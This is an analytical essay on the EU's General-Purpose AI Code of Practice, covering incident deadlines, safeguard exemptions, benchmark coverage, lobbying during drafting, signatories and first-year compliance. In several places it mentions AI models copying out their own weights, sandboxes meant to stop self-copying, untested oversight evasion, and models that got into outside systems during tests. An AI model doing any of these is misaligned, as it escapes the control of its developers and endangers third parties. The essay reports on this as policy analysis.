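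Larkfield updates the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. If Larkfield deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its earlier justification, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version to customers.

Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the moment Larkfield learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough.

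| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

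Larkfield then reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and it sends a final report within 60 days after that. It does not have to file an incident report for a near miss, but it may have to reassess its framework and update the Model Report.

### If a rival releases something riskier

The Safety and Security chapter has no clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has lowered its own. Companies have a reason to want one, because a developer that holds back a dangerous model while a competitor sells a more dangerous one loses customers and may not make anybody safer. But Commitment 4 ties the decision to proceed to the risks of the signatory's own model, so a competitor's recklessness does not justify going ahead.

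The chapter exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. Each powerful open release therefore exempts all weaker models from the security commitment, but their developers must still assess safety and decide whether to proceed.

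Larkfield also could not easily use a rival's risky model as its "safe reference model". It would need to know that model's design and safeguards in detail, which is rarely possible with a competitor's closed model. The exemption also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

The wording of the specified risks leaves a subtler loophole. Cyber offence, for example, includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. If a rival's model has already lowered those barriers, Larkfield could argue that its own model lowers them no further and therefore adds little risk. The Code neither endorses this argument nor rules it out, and it tells signatories to study the capabilities of other models on the market. If competitors each used the argument for one release after another, they could gradually reach a level of danger that none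 of them would have accepted in a single step.

The standards depend partly on what the industry does. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as what providers of the most capable models accept as best, and "state of the art" as something beyond that. When one developer invents a better test, the others come under pressure to adopt it, but if they all become less careful, the benchmark for judging each of them falls.

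The direct delay is modest. If Larkfield waited for a 20-day call for evaluators to close and then allowed 20 business days for testing, the two steps would take eight weeks, though it can do much of this during the last stages of training. Every signatory faces the same kind of delay, which makes the Code easier to follow than a promise that one company makes alone. But signatories share only a procedure, and each chooses the level of risk at which it must stop.

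### What signing changes

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission also promises to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments. Until August 2026, it treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

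A company that refuses to sign the code still has the four duties of Article 55 and must prove by other means that it meets them. A company can also sign only some chapters. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show separately that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for formal European standards, and the chapter's opening objectives include a warning that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Gardhouse and colleagues therefore overstate the Code's effect when they write that following it creates this presumption.

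It is less clear whether the Commission could fine Larkfield for breaking Commitment 4. The Commission insists that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention deciding whether to proceed. The Commission would have to argue that a company that releases a model after judging its risks unacceptable has failed to mitigate them. That argument looks strong, and the company's own files would contain the evidence. It would be much harder to make against a company with lenient criteria, because that company's files would show that it had judged the risks acceptable.

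### Requirements without methods

Several scholars complain that the Code specifies what developers must produce but not how. Kyrychenko and colleagues find "insufficient operational guidance" on turning its requirements into a working risk management system. They overstate the final text when they say it demands quantitative indicators of risk, but their complaint is stronger because a company may express its estimates in words.

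Gardhouse and colleagues similarly point out that the words "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave the choice of measures to the company. The safeguards the Code lists are examples, and none is mandatory. They also find little concrete guidance on loss of control, a risk the Code names without describing oversight protocols or emergency stops for AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). This criticism is slightly too harsh, because the security appendix does call for sandboxes (isolated computing environments) around models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. However, a sandbox inside the company does not contain an agent that a customer is running elsewhere.

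The drafters left so much open because a test written into the Code in 2025 could have been useless a year later. One recital calls the search for the most effective methods "an evolving challenge". Gardhouse and colleagues accept that flexibility may help the rules adapt. The drafters also asked the AI Office, in their statement, to issue continuing guidance on how to comply and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The Commission has since committed to reviewing the Code at least that often.

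They also asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, because someone has to judge whether a company's choices are appropriate. Hiring such people is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $241,000 to $422,000 in the European offices of the leading AI companies.

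The criticism fits some parts of the Code better than others. The chapter is precise about procedure, down to the number of days and sample outputs, but vague about how to measure a danger and how much of it to tolerate, which determine whether a model is released.

### How much public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how well public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. It examined six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, with 194,955 questions in total. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and most of the rest from BBQ, a test of social bias. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. To check the labels, human experts classified a sample of 597 questions. The model's agreement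 with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The benchmarks' coverage was uneven. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably (a question could count under several headings). No question tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. Five tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 31 tested offensive hacking.

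Prandi and colleagues also grouped these headings under the four specified risks. The Code gives no such grouping, so they made their own:

| Specified risk | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The high figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question about made-up facts or social bias. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, are directly about persuasion or deception. The figure for loss of control is also inflated. Of its 844 questions, 813 fall under misalignment with human intent, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories.

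The low figures partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. Their survey of company documents shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but they left it out of their six benchmarks. They also excluded coding tests, which are somewhat relevant to hacking. Their list of capabilities omits one of the final Code's 14, the capability to cause serious and persistent breaches of fundamental rights.

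The closest thing to a reply is in the study itself, where Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that tests the public cannot see do not help the public hold companies to account. The Code does not rely on benchmarks alone. It lists them alongside adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and it requires some open-ended testing. Larkfield could not meet its commitments with these six benchmarks, and the Code's drafters did not expect it to.

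Anyone can run the public benchmarks, so the AI Office could use them to compare companies' models, but the study found that they barely cover three of the four specified risks. For those three, the office depends on tests that each company designs or commissions, and it judges the results against risk tiers that the company also sets. One recital encourages signatories to share their evaluation methods, but no commitment requires it.

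## How the Code was negotiated and who signed it

The second draft of the Code required signatories to define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale", which would have made it harder for two companies to set their danger thresholds in different places. The drafters deleted the phrase three months later because they thought it contradicted the flexibility that the same passage gave companies. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains this change and many others in short notes. Comparing these notes with the lobbying papers that have become public gives a rough idea of who got what they wanted.

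### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Office had appointed 13 independent experts to write the text, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs, none of whom was supposed to have a financial interest in the outcome. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Participants sent in 427 written submissions before the drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

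The three public drafts appeared on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The experts had only five weeks between the first and the second, and they warned in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that none of it should be treated as settled. A passage might have stayed the same only because they had not got to it yet. A change between drafts is therefore not in itself a sign that somebody pressured the experts.

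The AI Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025. The AI Office missed that date, saying it wanted to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. STM represents academic publishers, who were among the rights holders objecting to the March draft. Spain and several other governments wanted a full revision, and in April the American government sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The final version came out on 10 July, ten weeks late. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, published their assessment that the Code was adequate.

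### External evaluation

The experts had proposed external testing from the start, as The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models* reported in November 2024. The second draft was more detailed, calling for "non-restrictive" access to models already on the market and naming the AI Office as a possible evaluator. An unsigned industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected that this went far beyond current practice, in which developers choose a few assessors and give them access under strict conditions.

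The third draft met most of these objections. It accepted access through an online interface as enough and allowed companies to set stricter criteria for researchers who wanted a model without its safeguards. Companies could also turn away an evaluator who would not protect trade secrets, even if that left them with no evaluator. The drafters explained that the AI Office did not need to be involved before release, and they gave companies until November 2025 to find suitable assessors.

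But the same draft required an outside assessment before release for every systemic risk the company had identified, unless the model was derived from an already assessed model or similarly safe to one. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, criticized much of the draft but counted this requirement as a clear improvement. The final Code kept the requirement and raised the minimum length of a public call for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days.

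This looks like ordinary bargaining. Developers won limits on how outside evaluators would work but failed to keep them out. Some of the limits were sensible regardless of who asked for them, because qualified evaluators were scarce and few companies would show an unreleased model to someone free to publish its design. The most damaging concession is probably the exemption for "similarly safe" models. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, expect it to matter little because developers want each new release to look different from the last. That may be true of flagship models, but it is less reassuring for a series of small upgrades.

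### Risks to fundamental rights

The first draft listed six systemic risks that every developer of the most capable models would have to assess. One was large-scale discrimination, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in its summary. By March 2025 the drafters had cut the list to four. They had merged the use of models to automate AI research into loss of control, and moved discrimination to a separate list of risks "for potential consideration", together with privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. Developers would have to assess a risk on that list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

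Google and Microsoft had asked for this in confidential papers they sent to EU governments about the second draft. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained the papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that both papers argued, in identical words, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged among the optional risks.

The experts gave a different reason, writing that the risks they had dropped were serious but better handled by other laws, including the Act's own rules for AI systems, the EU's data protection law and the Digital Services Act. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each. The Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rules for high-risk systems require the maker of a hiring tool to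 address only the risks it can reduce through its own design, which does not help if the bias comes from the underlying model. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that the Act makes model developers responsible for systemic risks whatever duties it places on others.

Of the three changes, this one looks most like the result of influence, because a specific request preceded a specific result, but that isn't proof. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but not why the experts agreed. There was also a decent legal argument for the change based on the Act's definition of systemic risk, since far weaker models discriminate too. On the other hand, one of the Act's recitals lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Where a law supports two readings, persistent lobbying for one may well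 decide which prevails, but the drafters' notes and the leaked papers aren't enough to establish whether that happened here.

Pressure from the other side also had some effect. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission expressing "great concern", and civil society groups sent joint letters. The final Code obliges signatories to look for other systemic risks in a structured way, and it adds a capability missing from the March list, the ability to cause serious and persistent breaches of fundamental rights. Four risks remain compulsory and discrimination is not one of them, so Torchio and Goodger are too generous in concluding that the final version no longer ranks risks. The omission is presumably why they want a future revision to add discrimination.

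### From eighteen commitments to twelve

The second draft included sample performance indicators and required reports every six months. The industry paper complained that this would have safety engineers writing redundant documents, and it objected to a proposal that developers commit a set percentage of engineering hours to certain work. Another unsigned paper in the German register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". The third draft dropped the indicators and the fixed reporting schedule, and the experts said they did this because of complaints about paperwork, "in particular" from providers.

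What remained in March was 18 commitments, 16 of them about safety and security. The July version has 12, of which ten are about safety and security, with 40 measures in all. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, describes the drop from 16 to ten as consolidation rather than removal. Some of the substance did change, though in both directions:

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
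|---|---|---|
| Protecting a model from theft | Meet a fixed outside standard designed to stop well-resourced criminals | Meet a goal the company sets, covering at least insiders and capable criminals |
| Updating the Model Report | After a material change in risk | Also every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Workers who report risks | A separate commitment not to retaliate | A guarantee within the commitment on responsibility for risk |
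| Records of serious incidents | Keep for three years | Keep for five years |
| Output that infringes copyright | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Appropriate technical safeguards |
| Publishing summaries | Where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The same, but not for "similarly safe" models |

The weaker rule on theft follows the industry paper's request for more "risk-based" and less prescriptive security measures. The publication rule weakened most clearly. The second draft required companies to publish redacted versions of their frameworks and reports, the third made this conditional, and the final text added an exemption. The experts said they were aligning the Code with the Act, which does not require publication. Yet they noted that publishing such documents was already common in the industry, so the duty would have been a very small burden for most developers.

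The third draft weakened a copyright provision in the second. A duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others became a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory correctly described changes like this as a pattern. The July text reversed the trend on copyright by replacing much of the soft wording with firm commitments.

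### Who had the drafters' ear

The chairs met companies that build general-purpose models in separate workshops, which the Commission announced openly. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invitees. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working groups and the large plenary meetings, where they submitted questions through an online tool, voted on one another's questions and could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression organisation Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

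When the European Commission published the second draft, it promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024). Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that they never received the minutes. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, so its tone should be discounted somewhat, but the workshops are a matter of public record.

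The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements of workshops for providers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain made a better defence, pointing out that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. Developers were indeed a small minority in the plenary, but they were also the only companies with separate workshops.

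The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the other two also had ties to large American technology companies. In June 2025 the groups complained about this to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultants seem to have mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he found them politically troubling.

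The more serious complaint concerns the last weeks of the negotiations. On 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year. Five members of the Parliament then made a similar charge, including Axel Voss and Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act. In a letter quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they objected to the late removal of text on public transparency and to weaker rules on risk. They asked how due process had been respected if most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while the Parliament had not been consulted.

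When the Code was published, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, which does not address who saw it first. If the report is right, the companies deciding whether to sign could comment on the final wording, but the elected legislature could not. People in the working groups also told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become noticeably less open from about the third draft. The two analysts still thought the Commission had run most of the process skilfully.

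### The industry's case that the Code went too far

Despite this access, industry groups were not satisfied. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, accepted that the safety chapter had become leaner. But he said the Code as a whole was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act, and that the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse since March.

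He had a point about scope. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models and test them adversarially, but not to bring in outsiders. A recital mentions independent external testing as one option, and the Code makes it the norm. Still, signing is voluntary, so the Code cannot force anyone to do more than the Act requires. The complaint would be much stronger if the Commission treated every departure from the Code as a breach of the law.

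### The list

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Aleph Alpha, which had lobbied in 2023 for rules that would exempt models, also signed. Other signatories include ServiceNow, the Canadian developer Cohere and small European firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA.

The figure of 21 overstates how many companies took on the Code's demanding rules for models with systemic risk. Most of the smaller signatories have no such model, so for them signing mainly means accepting the chapters on documentation and copyright.

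Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No Chinese developer has signed, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, though the Act still applies to any model they place on the EU market.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act (Kroet, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He added that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hurt European companies that build on them, and he cited European chief executives who had called for a delay.

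Meta, however, opposed the Code before the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati write that the company announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, while Corporate Europe Observatory reports only that Meta's top lobbyist ruled out signing without significant changes. The significant changes that followed did not persuade Meta to sign.

More than a year later, on 29 September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a two-page accord at the White House, as did Musk and the heads of other AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. In December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*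 (2026). These promises overlap a good deal with the Code's safety chapter, but the accord has no legal force, and no regulator can fine a company that ignores it. That suggests Meta objected less to outside checks than to making commitments to an authority that can enforce them. By then, several developers, including Meta, had also disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, so all of them had more reason to promise controls than in 2025.

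### What a signature buys

According to the European Commission, a company that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. It can also expect more requests than signatories for information and for access to its models, over each model's whole life, because the AI Office will know less about what it is doing.

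Although Meta refused to sign the Code, officials will probably still compare Meta's alternative against it. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and if the AI Office updates the text, they can decide whether to sign the new version.

The Commission also benefits from signatures. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that officials had made them "the currency of the Code's success", which let companies dilute the text by threatening not to sign. A civil society participant told the campaigners that the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The Act lets the Commission give a code general validity through an implementing act or write its own rules if no adequate code is ready. But using either power against the largest developers, with the deadline already past, would have been slow and politically difficult.

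### Did the EU bind the developers, or describe them?

Almost every leading Western developer signed at least the safety chapter. This may mean that the EU succeeded in binding them, or that the Code requires little beyond what they were already doing.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. The Code's central document, the Safety and Security Framework, resembles the safety policies that leading developers had already written for themselves. The March draft cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that developers made in 2024, to justify one of its measures. The Code also defines good practice largely by what the industry does. The companies signed only after the drafters had removed or softened several of the provisions the companies most disliked.

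But the second explanation can't be complete, because the industry complained in its own paper that the proposed access for outside evaluators went well beyond existing norms. The final text softened the access rules but kept the duty to bring evaluators in before release. Developers must now also give the AI Office a Model Report on each new model of this class. A company may promise tests and thresholds in a voluntary policy, but it can usually rewrite that policy without explaining the change to an official who can fine it.

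The signatures are weaker evidence for either view than they look. Companies had to comply with the Act whether or not they signed, so their choice was between following the Code and proving their compliance alone. A high rate of signature shows that most companies found the Code less burdensome, which could be true even of a demanding code if proving compliance alone was harder still.

xAI's choice is more informative, because it split the Code. It accepted the long chapter on catastrophic risks and left the one on copyright, which has a single commitment. A non-profit researcher who took part in the drafting told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance on external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Copyright rules affect the data that every model needs, while much of the safety chapter deals with risks that developers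 say they want to control anyway. For xAI at least, safety seems to have been the easier part to accept.

OpenAI has since published an account of how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), which appeared two days before the Commission could start imposing fines. A company could write such an account after changing its practices to fit the Code or after finding that they already did. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the developers did before August 2025 with what they did afterwards.

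## What developers did in the first year, before fines were possible

That comparison is hard to make for the year from 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, because most of what the companies did for the AI Office was not made public.

### The compliance dialogues

Until it could compel or fine anyone, the European Commission relied on meetings with companies, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". According to its AI Act help desk, the AI Office used them to receive information and to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" and expected to hold even more after August 2026. Its account doesn't include the number of meetings, the companies that attended, or any example of a practice that a company changed.

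The clearest public confirmation of technical meetings under the Code of Practice concerns Anthropic. ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the AI Office had held them regularly with the company since August 2025.

The secrecy has a decent reason, since a company will more readily show a bad test result to an official who won't publish it. But outsiders then have to judge the first year almost entirely from the training data summary, the only thing companies had to publish, and whatever else they chose to publish.

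### New frameworks, partly in the Code's words

Many developers had safety frameworks before the Code existed, so having one is little evidence that the Code changed what a developer did. When Anthropic announced that it would sign, it described the Code's principles as values it had long championed, which suggests that it did not expect the Code to change its practices.

OpenAI provides the best evidence of change. On 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it describes as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the Code requires. The document covers the Code's four specified risks, and its definition of cyber offence repeats the Code's phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the same phrase in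 its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template it built mainly from the Code.

OpenAI wrote the document for both the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires such a framework, so much of it could exist without the EU law. Its threshold for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, comes from the California law.

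Harmful manipulation is the exception, because the California law does not list it. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI made testing for disinformation voluntary instead of mandatory. A year later, manipulation was back among the risks the company says it addresses, and the Code is the most likely reason. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", thinks monitoring after release works better than testing before it, and lists no risk tiers for manipulation, though it lists three for each of the other risks. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI's framework falls short of this requirement unless the confidential version contains them.

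OpenAI's framework is also narrower in scope than the Code. It applies to released models and only "in some cases" to models OpenAI uses internally, whereas a signatory's decision to proceed under the Code also covers development.

Other companies acted at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. Meta did this despite refusing to sign the Code, which suggests that California's law or pressure from its peers also influenced companies.

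### What independent assessors found

In the middle of the year, researchers at the non-profit SaferAI published the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers recorded the reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

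Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity doesn't fully explain the low scores. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

The researchers scored public documents against a standard more demanding than the Code, so the scores don't measure compliance with it. They also checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Signatories may have given the AI Office more information than they published. Even so, the Code covers both risk tolerance and responsibility for risk, and four months into the first year the public frameworks were weak on both.

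Mediafax's *Agenții AI au fost testați după noile reguli ale UE* describes a second test, which concerned a different part of the law. Aithos ran 12 models as autonomous agents through scenarios based on the Act's banned practices, such as social scoring and exploiting vulnerable users, and on EU data protection law. Claude Opus complied in 54% of scenarios, the French company Mistral's model in under 12% and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's in 7%. Aithos did not tell the models to follow European law because it wanted to see how they behave by default. The scores give some indication of what a careless customer might get from these models, but they don't show whether the developers met their duties, because the Act does not require a model to refuse every illegal request.

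### The missing summaries

Training data is the one area where an outsider can check compliance directly, and the result was poor.

With support from Mozilla, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a grading scheme for training data summaries and applied it to the five they reviewed in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including Hugging Face's for its SmolLM model and the one for Apertus, a Swiss open model, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. In March 2026, seven months after the duty began, they found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

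Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, but OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, too late for the extension. A year later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the company's European compliance. It covered testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content but did not mention training summaries.

Legal exposure is a likelier explanation than cost, since a summary could help rights holders who are suing or considering it. Blankvoort and colleagues attribute the industry's growing secrecy about data partly to a wish to avoid liability. Cost is an unconvincing excuse because small teams of researchers managed the task.

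By August 2026, according to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office sent them formal requests for information that month. The total number of companies without a published summary may be higher, because this count excludes any that talked to the AI Office but published nothing.

### Outside testers and incident reports

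External testing is harder to trace to the Code. OpenAI says it had involved outside experts for years, and Britain's AI Security Institute was testing leading models without legal power to do so.

The terms on which outside testers get access matter more than whether testing takes place. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer's arrangements, apparently Google DeepMind's, since they refer to that company's "Critical Capability Levels". Outside testers chose their own methods, and the developer did not log their inputs. But after the testers handed over their data and analyses, the company's own experts rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. This arrangement gives the company useful evidence, but it falls well short of an independent verdict.

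There is no comparable public record of serious incidents. Reports go to the AI Office and are not published, so outsiders cannot tell how many it received in the first year.

### When a rival releases something riskier

The Code gives signatories no permission to lower their safeguards because a competitor has done so. Some of their own policies do.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

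The clause seems to have remained in place through the first year. On 31 July 2026 the company still described the Preparedness Framework as the version "updated in 2025", and two months earlier OpenAI (2026) had called it the foundation of its approach. Under the new document for regulators, which was written with the Code in mind, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. That document's passages on accepting and reducing risk contain no exception like the one in the Preparedness Framework, which lets the company reconsider its requirements when a rival misbehaves.

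Other developers expressed the idea less directly. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it thought all developers should do together. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, used the test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which a model cannot do if a rival's model already enables it. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

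Whether such clauses fit the Code depends on how one measures risk. Suppose a reckless rival's release raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 5%, and OpenAI then considers releasing a similar model with weaker safeguards. Without the rival's release, OpenAI's model would have raised the chance from 1% to 4%. Because attackers already have the rival's model, it would raise the chance only from 5% to 5.1%.

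OpenAI's clause counts only the extra 0.1 points, which OpenAI could easily call not meaningful. Commitment 4 of the Code covers risks "stemming from the model", which most naturally means the 3 points the model would add by itself. If OpenAI had told the AI Office that it would accept at most 1 point, counting 0.1 points would permit the release and counting 3 would forbid it. The Code's wording leaves some room for counting only the extra risk, but a signatory that did so would have to put the change on record with the AI Office. That requirement does not apply to Meta, which never signed the Code.

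### The Mythos episode

In April 2026 the Commission found out how far it could get by asking.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human. It withheld the model from the public and gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (Info.sk, 2026) reports that the only partner outside the United States was Britain's AI Security Institute. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) notes that the institute published its test results within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network.

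The Commission first asked for information. On 17 April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed talks with Anthropic and noted that the company had signed the Code, which he said requires companies to address risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026)). The Act itself mainly binds companies that place a model on the EU market, and Mythos was not yet available there. By 4 May Anthropic had briefed officials on the model's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026).

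Three days later Regnier said that there had been four or five meetings and that Anthropic owed the Commission transparency, guarantees and a reduction of the risks. The dispute was partly about access, although he insisted that it was not, as quoted in Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). The day before, the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, had told a European Parliament committee that the talks had not produced access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regnier also said that once the AI Office had its powers in August, the Commission would make sure to get access "if needed".

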